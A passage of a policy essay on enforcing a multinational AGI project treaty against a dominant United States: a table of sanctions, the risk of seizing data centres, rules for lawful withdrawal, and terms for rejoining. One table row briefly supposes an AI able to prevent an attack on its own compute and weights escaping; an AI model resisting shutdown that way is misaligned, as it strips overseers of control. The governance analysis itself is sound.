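| Cutting American access to partners' sites | Minutes, if prepared | Removes half of the project's chips, but no American ones | Little effect |
| Withdrawing staff | Days to weeks | Slows research that people still direct | Almost no effect |
| Trade sanctions | Weeks to months | Costs money | Weak; the partners may need the products more |
| Stopping chip supply | Months | Limits growth, leaves existing chips running | Some effect until new factories open |
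| Starting a rival project | Years | None | Too late |
| Destroying compute | Minutes to days | Could stop it | Works only before the weights escape and if the AI can't prevent the attack |

The partners should therefore apply the quick measures automatically and start the slow ones at the first serious sign of a breach. The Netherlands could pass a law in advance that suspends exports of lithography machines when four founders find a violation. As with snapback, the suspension would continue unless members voted to end it.

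### Seizing the data centres

MacAskill's fear of a seizure just after AGI resembles Baruch's fear about atomic plants, but without the warning time. A country that seized a reactor still had to make the bomb, whereas seizing a data centre while it is running AGI may give a country everything it needs within minutes.

Before AGI, a seizure would gain the United States little. The Texas site would add about a tenth to the country's chips, but the United States would lose the partners' money, staff and goodwill. After AGI, it would gain the most valuable model in the world. The temptation therefore grows suddenly, just as the partners' other means of pressure are failing.

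MacAskill's draft lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. The founders could also have this committee give a warning well before that point, based on agreed test results. The warning would automatically require the project to run its best models only at sites where several members' inspectors were present, give partners their own encrypted copies, and stop training until they had them. If the United States objected to these steps, the partners would learn something about its intentions while they could still stop supplying chips and staff.

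### Leaving lawfully

A dominant member could leave without breaking the agreement, by giving notice, waiting and keeping the buildings, the staff and whatever else its courts allow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects, and the AI Futures Project's estimates support this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project thinks inspectors could trace all but 1.5% of existing chips. For the United States, the untraced chips would amount to about 16,000 H100s, which would need about four years for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, whereas a government that left openly could use all its chips the next day.

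Astral Codex Ten also notes that such agreements vary widely in how long they last. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, while the Iran deal lasted barely two years. Founders of a joint AI project should assume that at least one American president will want to leave it.

Intelsat's three months' notice would be too short at the present pace of AI, and a year would give the partners more time to prepare. The treaty should also settle what the departing member takes with it. The simplest rule would return its money but not let it keep the weights. It would give up its pieces of the key, and inspectors would stay until they had watched staff erase its readable copies of the weights. The limit on training runs would bind it throughout the notice period.

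The United States could ignore all this, but then it would be breaking the agreement openly and the prepared penalties would apply. The treaty should also keep its temporary rules in force until members agree on permanent ones. Otherwise the United States could wait for the temporary rules to expire without withdrawing.

A later American government might want to rejoin the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that has cheated could rebuild trust by accepting more openness and more intrusive inspections for a while. For a joint project, that could mean a year of unlimited challenge inspections at American sites and a full count of the chips. The partners should offer these terms in advance and lift their sanctions in stages as the United States meets them, because a government that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has little reason to stop violating the agreement.
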